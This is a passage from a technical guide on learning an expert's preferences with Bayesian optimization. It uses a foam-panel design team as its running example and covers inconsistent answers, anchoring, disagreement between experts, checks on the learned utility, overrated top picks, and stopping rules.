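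People may also answer differently at first because the task is new. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) excluded online participants' first session from part of its analysis for this reason. A few practice questions would serve the same purpose for the foam engineer.

### Contradictory cycles

Sometimes an expert prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can fit all three answers, but a cycle doesn't prove that the expert lacks stable preferences. If the true order is A, B, C and each answer is independently wrong with probability *e*, the chance of a cycle is

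*e*(1 − *e*)² + *e*²(1 − *e*) = *e*(1 − *e*).

With an error rate of 10%, the team should expect cycles in 9% of such sets of three questions. If the team repeats the questions, the same cycle has at most an 8% chance of recurring by chance. A cycle that keeps recurring therefore suggests a cause other than random error.

One possible cause is a rule of thumb. For example, the engineer might pick the stiffer panel when the weights differ by 100 grams or less, and the lighter panel when they differ by more.

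| Panel | Stiffness (N/mm) | Weight (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 27 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.16 |

She prefers panel 2 to panel 1 and panel 3 to panel 2, because each is stiffer than the one before and only 80 grams heavier. But she prefers panel 1 to panel 3, which is 160 grams heavier. Her preferences form a cycle even though she followed her rule without error.

Chau, González and Sejdinovic (2020), in *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes*, developed a model that can represent such cycles. The usual model predicts a choice from the difference *g*(*y*₁) − *g*(*y*₂). They replace it with a general function *h*(*y*₁, *y*₂), which only has to change sign when the two options swap places. A Gaussian process learns *h* directly, using a kernel that measures how similar the pair (*y*₁, *y*₂) is to another pair (*z*₁, *z*₂):

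*k*(*y*₁, *z*₁)*k*(*y*₂, *z*₂) − *k*(*y*₁, *z*₂)*k*(*y*₂, *z*₁).

In simulations with 30 items, the criterion for each comparison depended on hidden characteristics of the two items. As the number of possible criteria grew, the usual model became much less accurate, while the general model's accuracy stayed fairly steady. On real data about fights between chameleons, the general model predicted 78% of outcomes and the usual model 51%. For fights between flat lizards, the difference was not statistically significant. The other real datasets covered American football games and citations between papers, so none of the real datasets shows how often one person's preferences form cycles.

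The general model is probably a poor first choice for the foam team. The usual model did better when the simulated preferences had a single criterion and comparisons were few. A model that contains a cycle also may not identify a best panel. If a cycle keeps returning, the team should show the engineer all three panels together and ask the reason for each choice. For people with several conflicting utilities, *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (2023) offers another approach based on Pareto dominance instead of a single ranking.

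### The influence of other options

An expert's choice between two options can change when a third appears. De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities*, give a hypothetical example in which 70% of people choose a trip to Paris and 30% choose a trip to London, both with free coffee. When a London trip without coffee is added, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40%. The logistic model cannot produce this result, because in that model a new option can only reduce the shares of the others.

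In De Peuter and colleagues' model, people have stable utilities but perceive them imperfectly. They combine a rough impression of each option's overall value with rough judgements about which option is better on each property. For example, London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, and this easy comparison makes London with coffee look better than it did before. Exact calculations with this model are too slow for learning preferences, so the researchers trained neural networks to approximate the model.

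They tested the model on four sets of human choices. In one, people had picked the more compact voting district from each pair, and small groups had separately ranked six sets of districts. The researchers measured how well the utility function learned from the pairs reproduced those rankings, with a score of 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The new model scored 0.62 and the logistic model 0.16. If there were no ties, the new model put 81% of pairs in the same order as the rankings, and the logistic model 58%.

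The new model improved the prediction of choices much less, reducing the total prediction penalty on the same data by about 2%. A model can therefore predict an expert's choices almost as well as a rival while representing their preferences much less accurately. For choices between cars, an earlier model that learns context effects from data predicted slightly better than the new one.

The voting-district result also shows that the choice model matters even when people see only two options. If the foam engineer compares eight properties, she may favour a panel that is slightly better on five of them over one that is much better on the other three. The team can check whether panels with many small advantages are chosen more often than the utility model predicts, then ask about the larger differences separately. If a question includes more than two panels, the team should repeat the important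 choices without the weakest option.

### Anchoring on early examples

People often start from the first value they see and adjust too little. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes this in experiments on pricing gambles. When people liked a gamble, they tended to start from the amount they could win and lower it to account for the odds and possible losses. The adjustment was imprecise, so the starting amount had a large effect on the price.

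The same thing could happen in an indifference adjustment. Suppose the engineer changes the weight of panel C until she considers C as good as panel B. If the slider starts at 1.4 kg, she stops at 1.32 kg, which implies an exchange rate of 83. If it starts at 1.1 kg, she stops at 1.28 kg, which implies 125. Starting some adjustments from each end shows how far apart the stopping points are, and averaging the two weights reduces the effect of the starting point.

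Early designs can also narrow a search. Chan and colleagues compared 20 people who used an optimizer with 20 who searched alone. Six of those who searched alone described a form of anchoring, such as spending most of their time fine-tuning and leaving many alternatives untried. The optimizer explored a wider range, but a preference-based system can also narrow the search if it keeps asking about designs similar to the expert's early favourites. The team can begin with a wide spread of panels and later ask again about some that are far from those favourites.

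Another remedy is to give less weight to answers that are likely to be biased. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed consistency *β* by question when training models to score answers. On a dataset in which three-quarters of the responses were biased, this method was right 67.6% of the time, while versions with a fixed or random *β* were right about 1.7% of the time. That test had correct answers to check against, but no such answers exist for an engineer's preferences.

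### Experts who disagree

If two engineers share the job of answering, the system may mistake their disagreements for noise. Repeated questions can separate the two. Suppose each engineer agrees with their own earlier answers 82% of the time. If they had the same preferences and made independent errors, they would also agree with each other 82% of the time. Suppose they actually agree on only 60% of pairs. If their true preferences differ on a share *d* of the pairs, then

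0.82(1 − *d*) + 0.18*d* = 0.60,

so *d* is about 34%. More questions would not remove this disagreement.

Pooling several experts' answers can create a cycle even when each expert is consistent. Suppose three engineers rank the panels A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as the *Condorcet paradox*. The team should fit a separate utility function for each engineer, look for panels that all of them like, and leave any remaining trade-off to whoever is responsible for the decision.

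### Preferences constructed during questioning

All these remedies assume that the expert already has a preference for the system to find. In "The Construction of Preference", Slovic argues that people often construct their preferences while answering, especially when a decision is complex or unfamiliar. In a later book with the same title, Lichtenstein and Slovic add that people may use whatever cues are available, "even when these cues lead us astray".

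The main evidence comes from asking people for the same preference in two ways. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, gamblers chose between two bets with the same expected winnings, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. They chose each about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

A later experiment found that only 10% of these reversals involved a true cycle in people's preferences. The other 90% arose because choosing and pricing gave different results.

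The effect also appears in choices without gambles. In a problem about road safety, 67% of people chose a programme that saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would choose it. Slovic explains that people give the most important property more weight when they choose between options than when they fill in a figure to match them. Comparisons may therefore make stiffness look more important to the foam team than indifference adjustments do. The team should estimate an exchange rate from each type of answer before combining them.

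If Slovic is right, an expert's early answers may not describe the preference she eventually forms, and the system's questions may help shape that preference. Suppose the system keeps showing the foam engineer pairs of panels that differ mainly in weight. She pays more attention to weight and chooses lighter panels, so the system raises its estimate of how much weight matters to her and shows her even more of these pairs. Regret would also no longer have a fixed meaning, because the utility function used to calculate it would depend on which questions the system had asked.

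The team could test for this by running two sessions a week apart that start with different kinds of pairs and end with the same ten questions. If her answers to those ten differ more than her usual error rate explains, the earlier questions have probably influenced her.

The problem may be limited. De Peuter and colleagues' model shows that people with stable preferences can still be swayed by a third option, an effect some researchers had taken as a sign that stable preferences don't exist. The model doesn't explain why people sometimes choose one option but put a higher price on the other. However, Slovic reports that two research teams eliminated these reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. People in those markets may have discovered what they wanted, or they may only have learned to be consistent. An engineer who has worked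 with foam for years may also have firmer preferences than someone pricing an unfamiliar gamble.

### Allowing preferences to change

One response is to give recent answers more weight. The system could multiply the weight of each existing answer by 0.97 whenever a new one arrives. After 75 answers, the oldest would have about a tenth of its original weight, and the whole set would count as much as 30 full answers. If the expert's preferences haven't changed, this loses a lot of useful information. A simpler alternative is a sliding window, which uses only answers from a recent period. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) includes this method in its tests.

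The system also has to keep asking questions that could reveal a change in preferences. In *PREFER* (2026), a system for personalised review summaries, two methods adapted to a simulated shift in preferences with some delay, and the one that chose some of its content at random recovered better. *PEARL* (2026) simulated users, 75% of whom changed their preferences quickly and then settled. A method that kept exploring during the change finished 3.6 points ahead of one that always chose what looked best.

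However, an answer from the middle of a difficult session could be less representative than one from the day before. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but the shifts disappeared within 15 minutes in one experiment and within a week in another. The foam team should therefore repeat a few important questions after a break before it discounts the older answers.

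The system should also ask again when new panels arrive from the laboratory, because the engineer may learn something by handling them. *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (2024) notes that an expert may want to reverse an answer after seeing the results, and suggests allowing this in future work. If she reverses an answer, the system should ask why, because she may only have corrected a wrong forecast of which recipe would perform better. If she understood the figures but now values stiffness less, her preference has changed, and the new answer should replace the old one in the utility model.

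### The designer's sense of control

Chan and colleagues' study shows how it feels to work with an optimizer. In it, 40 novice designers adjusted how a virtual hand responds when someone reaches for an object in virtual reality, aiming to make selection fast and accurate. Half chose their own settings, and the other half tested 40 designs the optimizer proposed and then picked from the best.

| | Designer in charge | Optimizer in charge |
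|---|---|---|
| Average position error | 2.2 cm | 1.5 cm |
| Average time to select an object | 1.12 s | 1.19 s |
| Time spent designing | 52 min | 78 min |
| Score for expressiveness | 44.9 | 23.0 |
| Score for mental demand | 14.9 | 8.4 |

The improvement in accuracy was statistically significant, but the difference in selection time was not. People who worked with the optimizer found the task less mentally demanding but felt less in control and felt less ownership of the result. One participant knew which setting to reduce but had no way to tell the system. Another wanted to skip designs that clearly wouldn't work. Ten said they wanted some explanation of what the optimizer was doing.

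The optimizer in this study learned from measurements of speed and accuracy, so the results don't show how a loss of control affects answers about preferences. Losing control could make those answers worse. *The Human in the Infinite Loop* cites earlier research in which people deliberately gave flawed feedback to systems that failed to satisfy them. *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) tries to give designers more influence by letting them guide the search in ordinary language. The foam team could let the engineer skip a question, propose a panel of her own, or explain why the system is searching in the wrong place.

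### Evidence from simulated experts

Nearly all the evidence about which algorithm works best comes from simulated experts, who have a fixed utility function, never get tired, and usually make independent errors. The main tests by Lin and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Burnat all used such experts. Even in the banner-ad study, the researchers compared algorithms using simulated answers, and the 11 designers tested only whether it helped to have the system handle predicted click rates. Other studies with real experts are often smaller. One expert judged the pushes of the robot arm in Ghent, and three operators tuned the food extruder.

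Some simulations include more realistic mistakes. In *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026), a simulated expert can be accurate about familiar designs and less reliable as designs become less familiar. But researchers still have to decide which mistakes to include and how large to make them.

Replaying recorded human answers is a useful compromise. De Peuter and colleagues had between 530 and 1,060 answers from each of 75 people who had judged the value of rental properties. Their system chose 25 questions from each person's record and used only those answers to predict the rest. After every question, their models predicted the remaining choices significantly better than the logistic model did. A replay preserves people's real inconsistencies, but it can't show how they would have responded to a different sequence of questions, so it can't test whether the questioning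 itself changes what they want.

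## Checking the learned utility and deciding when to stop

The foam team can check the fitted utility only by testing its predictions, such as which panel the engineer will choose next and whether she will like the panel it ranks highest. The team doesn't know her true utility function, so it can't compare the fitted utility with the true one, as researchers can when they simulate an expert.

### Predicting answers the model has not seen

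The simplest check is to fit the model without some of the engineer's answers and count how many of those it predicts correctly. If she errs on 10% of these pairs, even a model that matched her preferences perfectly would predict only about 90% of her answers. Repeating some questions gives a rough estimate of that limit.

A test on 20 held-out pairs can identify a bad model, but it can't reliably distinguish a good one from a fairly good one. A perfect model would predict 90% of the expert's answers in the long run, so the standard error of its score on 20 pairs is √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 7 percentage points. It would get 15 or fewer right about 4% of the time. A model that predicts only 75% of her answers in the long run would still get 18 or more right 9% of the time.

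The pairs that the algorithm chose are unsuitable for this test. Rules such as EUBO favour good panels, which are often close in utility. If *λ* is 0.5 and two panels differ by 0.1, the engineer picks the better one only 56% of the time, so even a perfect model would score 56%. The algorithm also favours pairs whose outcomes its own model predicts with low confidence, which makes that model look worse than one that wasn't used to choose the pairs.

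Many pairs drawn at random from the whole range are too easy because they include a panel that sags. The team should draw the test pairs at random from panels it would seriously consider, and mix these pairs into ordinary sessions. After the test, it can add the answers to the training data.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Drug Discovery*, ran a much larger test. They fitted a Gaussian process to 80% of 1,200 comparisons between molecules and used it to predict the expert answers for the rest. It was right about 80% of the time, against 61% for a linear model and 74% for a linear model with interactions between properties, so the test helped to choose the model. Whether 80% accuracy is good depends on how consistent the expert is. A model could not be expected to do better if the expert errs 20% of the time, but there would be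 much room for improvement if the expert errs only 5% of the time.

They also had an outside check, because some molecules in the library were already approved drugs or in late clinical trials. Using one chemist's preferences, the search found up to 16 of the 37 known drugs for one target after screening 6% of the library. The foam team could similarly check whether its model gives high ratings to panels the engineer has liked for years.

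### Finding a missing property

Suppose the engineer repeats 90% of her earlier answers, which implies an error rate of about 5%. A perfect model would then predict about 95% of her choices. If the fitted model predicts only 70%, her inconsistency can't explain the gap. Either the utility function has the wrong shape or she is judging something the model leaves out.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes an automatic version of this check for robots. The robot estimates *β*, the consistency of the person's guidance, instead of fixing it. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that its list of features can't explain the person's behaviour and starts learning a new feature. Carelessness would also produce a low *β*, so the foam team should look at the expert's answers to repeated questions before drawing that conclusion.

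Because comparing figures on a screen can't reveal a missing property, some of the test pairs must be real panels. The clearest sign is that she rejects a panel the model rates highly and gives a reason, such as its smell, that appears nowhere in the outcome list. Before adding a property, the team should rule out two other explanations:

| What happens | Probable fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
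| The panel measures worse than predicted | Outcome model | Update it with the measurements |
| She also dislikes the measured figures on paper | Utility model | Ask more about similar outcomes |
| She likes the figures but rejects the panel | Missing property | Ask why, then start measuring it |

Such gaps are common enough to plan for. *Towards Autonomous Experimentation* (2025), on alloy design, notes that teams often formulate a campaign badly at first, even with expert advice. The expert can write the reason in a free-text box like the one in Kobalczyk and colleagues' system.

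Measuring everything just in case would also add irrelevant features, which can make the learned utility worse. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots from comparisons and varied the number of irrelevant features. In an arm-reaching task, performance fell almost in proportion to that number. The team should add the property the expert named and leave out those she has no reason to care about.

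A listed property can also have had little effect on her answers so far. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) identifies such properties from a person's earlier demonstrations, removes the robot's unjustified confidence about them, and aims new comparisons at them. The robot also tells the person which properties to focus on. In simulation, correcting the robot's confidence improved on standard question selection by up to 30.8% when questions were few. In a user study, both the correction and telling people what to focus on helped. But the method needs a list of candidate properties, so it can't discover a smell that nobody has listed. Directing the engineer's attention to a property might also make her value it more.

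### Why the top-rated design is probably overrated

A model can pass the held-out test and still recommend a bad design. Tien and colleagues fitted *reward functions*, the robot-learning counterpart of utility functions, to 52,326 comparisons in each of three tasks. The functions correctly predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons. But when the researchers trained robots to maximise these functions, the robot in the scratching task succeeded only 1% of the time, compared with 97% for one trained on the true reward.

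In a feeding task, nearly all the examples showed a spoon approaching the mouth from the front. The fitted function therefore rewarded movement in that direction without limit, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. The function rated this behaviour more than twice as highly as correct feeding. The held-out pairs didn't expose the error because they came from the same kind of examples as the training pairs.

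In a small example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the learned score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature.

| Option | How often it occurs | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score ranks the two common options correctly. In a test on random pairs of different options, it is right 92% of the time. But an optimizer picks option 3, which is the worst.

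Even random errors have a similar effect. Suppose the true utilities of 100 panels have a standard deviation of 1, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The panel with the highest estimate is overrated by 0.56 on average, because a panel is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. Ma and Zhao (2026) prove in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* that this overrating can grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, even if the model is unbiased overall.

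A Gaussian process pulls uncertain estimates towards the average, which would remove the bias if all its assumptions were correct. They are false if the model leaves out a property or assumes the wrong shape. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no assignment could raise employment. A standard method that relied on a predictive model still reported gains of around 60%. The paper also shows that using separate data to choose and to evaluate a policy doesn't reliably prevent such false gains. Likewise, two foam models fitted to different halves of the engineer's answers would both leave out the smell.

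Random checks are a poor way to find panels that the model badly overrates. If 1% of panels are badly overrated, a random check of 20 misses them all 82% of the time. But if overrated panels always rank first, the top pick among 100 has a 63% chance of being one of them. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend testing the model's own top picks. On three design tasks, a measure based on such tests had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with search performance, given plenty of tests. For *R*², the usual measure of accuracy, the correlation fell as low as 0.33.

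*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found that a low-compute aerodynamic model often predicted good performance for aircraft wings that the full simulation could not process. Of 6,629 requests for a full simulation, 4,009 returned no score. Once each of the study's five standard optimizers had successfully tested at least one wing, it recommended the best of those it had successfully tested. This is a sensible rule for foam panels too.

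Making the top-ranked panel corrects errors in its predicted stiffness and weight, and showing it to the engineer corrects errors in its predicted utility. Suppose the model predicts a utility of 2.0 for a new panel, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and 1.0 for the familiar panel B, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If *λ* is 0.5 and the two estimates are independent, the predicted chance that she chooses the new panel is 82%. If she chooses B, the update lowers the new panel's expected utility to 1.14 and raises B's to 1.05. That one answer removes almost all of the new panel's predicted advantage and also lowers the expected utility of similar panels. The team should ask for her reason before entering the answer, because if she rejected the panel for its smell, the update would wrongly attribute her choice to stiffness or weight.

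More answers of the ordinary kind would correct such errors slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained language models to score written responses, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest true gain that optimisation could achieve rose roughly in line with √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, and √log *M* grows by only 40% over that range. However, the engineer can aim comparisons at the options the model currently scores highest, which this study did not do.

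### Checking for a better neighbour

There may also be a similar panel that is both stiffer and lighter than the recommended one. A search guided by an estimated utility can miss it, because the search doesn't have to end on the Pareto front. *User-Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality* (Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) adds a local search to the usual loop of EUBO questions and experiments.

From a newly tested design, their method estimates how each property changes with each setting. Suppose one more unit of filler adds 2 units of weight and removes 1 unit of softness, while one more unit of curing temperature adds 1 unit to both. Giving weight a share of one-third and softness two-thirds cancels the effect of filler and leaves the effect of temperature. Lowering the temperature therefore improves both properties. In general, the method chooses shares *αᵢ*, which are at least zero and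 add up to 1, to minimise

‖sum over *i* of *αᵢ*∇*fᵢ*(*x*)‖²,

where every *fᵢ* is a property to reduce and ∇*fᵢ* lists its slopes. If the minimum is zero, no small step improves every property at once. Otherwise, the method steps against the weighted slope and repeats the calculation.

The slopes come from the surrogate and may be wrong, so the method also runs experiments chosen to make them more accurate. One local search can take ten steps with two experiments each, so the system starts one only when recent rounds have brought no improvement.

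Ip and colleagues tested the method on six simulated problems, with 20 runs of 100 experiments each. It finished closer to the Pareto front and with lower regret than the loop without local search. Using the predicted slopes without extra experiments did about as poorly as having no local search. Adding a test at every step was enough on the synthetic problems, but on the three engineering problems the method also needed the experiments that improve the predicted slopes. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Gradients* (Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reported the same advantage across 100 runs on four of these problems.

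The gain in utility per experiment was not statistically significant on two of the six problems, including vehicle safety. The other *p*-values are probably too small, because the researchers compared median curves, whose successive points are not independent. Measuring results per question also favors the method, because it runs more experiments between questions. The simulated experts always preferred an outcome that was better in every listed property, but an engineer who thinks a panel can be too stiff would not always do so.

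Making twenty panels for one local search would use half the foam team's budget. To check with only one panel, the team can search the outcome model for a nearby recipe that it predicts will be clearly stiffer and lighter, then make that panel and show it to her.

### When to stop

| Stop when | What the rule misses |
|---|---|
| The budget is spent | Whether the last tests were worth their cost, or another would have been |
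| The best next step is worth less than it costs | Gains that need several steps, and faults outside the model |
| The recommendation stays the same | A model that is stable but wrong |
| The expert has tried to beat the result and is satisfied | Good designs that she would not think of |

A fixed budget is easy to enforce, and most simulations in this field use one. The value-based rule is meant to save money by stopping earlier. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* proposes stopping when no untested design has an expected improvement greater than the cost of testing it. With a suitable rule for choosing tests, the expected sum of regret and costs is then no worse than if testing had stopped at the first test. Many other stopping rules fail to meet even this modest guarantee in practice.

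To decide whether the improvement is worth $1,000 and a week of work, the team can again convert utility into weight. If 1 kg of extra weight lowers utility by 50, an expected improvement of 0.5 is equivalent to saving 10 grams per panel. Before stopping, the team should also check whether a block of several questions would be worth asking.

Early estimates can also trigger a stop by accident. The paper's main experiments therefore ignored stopping signals during the first 20 tests and averaged the signal over 20 tests when the search space was large. The rule ranked in the top three of seven on 21 to 28 of 35 machine-learning tuning tasks, depending on the costs and the search method. Simpler rules did better on two of three datasets in another benchmark, including one that stops after five tests without improvement. A foam team with 40 panels can't average the signal over 20 tests, but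 it could require the signal to persist for two batches.

A stable recommendation is reassuring only if the system has kept testing strong alternatives and its model can represent the engineer's goal. The recommendation may also keep switching between two equally good panels, so it is better to track the expected loss from stopping than which panel is recommended.

Only the engineer's own attempts to beat the result can expose a fault that the model cannot represent. A few failed attempts prove little, as with the operators of the food extruder, and she may give up because she is tired. She could start trying earlier, as in the loop Yu and colleagues describe, where the expert can reject all the proposed experiments and suggest another. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) lets the expert stop when the remaining feasible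 candidates offer too little improvement, but warns that the expert's stated requirements may not reflect the true objective.

The foam team could combine these rules by reserving three of its 40 panels for the engineer's own ideas. Once no panel or block of questions has seemed worthwhile for two batches, she would use those three to try to beat the best tested panel. If she succeeds, the search should continue while there is money left.

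### Rehearsing with a simulated expert

Before taking up the engineer's time, the team can run the whole loop on a computer with a simulated expert whose utility function the team wrote.

1. Use the real budget and many random starts. *Comparative Explanations* ran each test 40 times, and each run began with four random comparisons before the system chose its own questions.
2. Pick a utility function that rewards an improvement in every property, if the real expert would. Ip and colleagues add that it should be possible to make any design on the Pareto front the unique favourite by changing the function's parameters.
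3. Give the expert realistic faults, including errors on close pairs, occasional slips and ties.
4. Include an expert who guides the search badly. The bioprocess study used four simulated personas, one of them adversarial.
5. Run a plain version with random questions and a fixed timetable. If the elaborate version is no better, use the plain one.
6. Record the true utility of the panel that the team would actually choose, and what each stopping rule would have gained or lost.
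7. Add an expert whose utility the model cannot represent. For example, subtract a penalty for the smell of filler when she judges real panels, and leave smell out of the outcome list. The loop will probably recommend a bad panel, and the team should see whether its checks catch the fault before the budget runs out. If they don't, it should show the real engineer more finished panels, and show them earlier.
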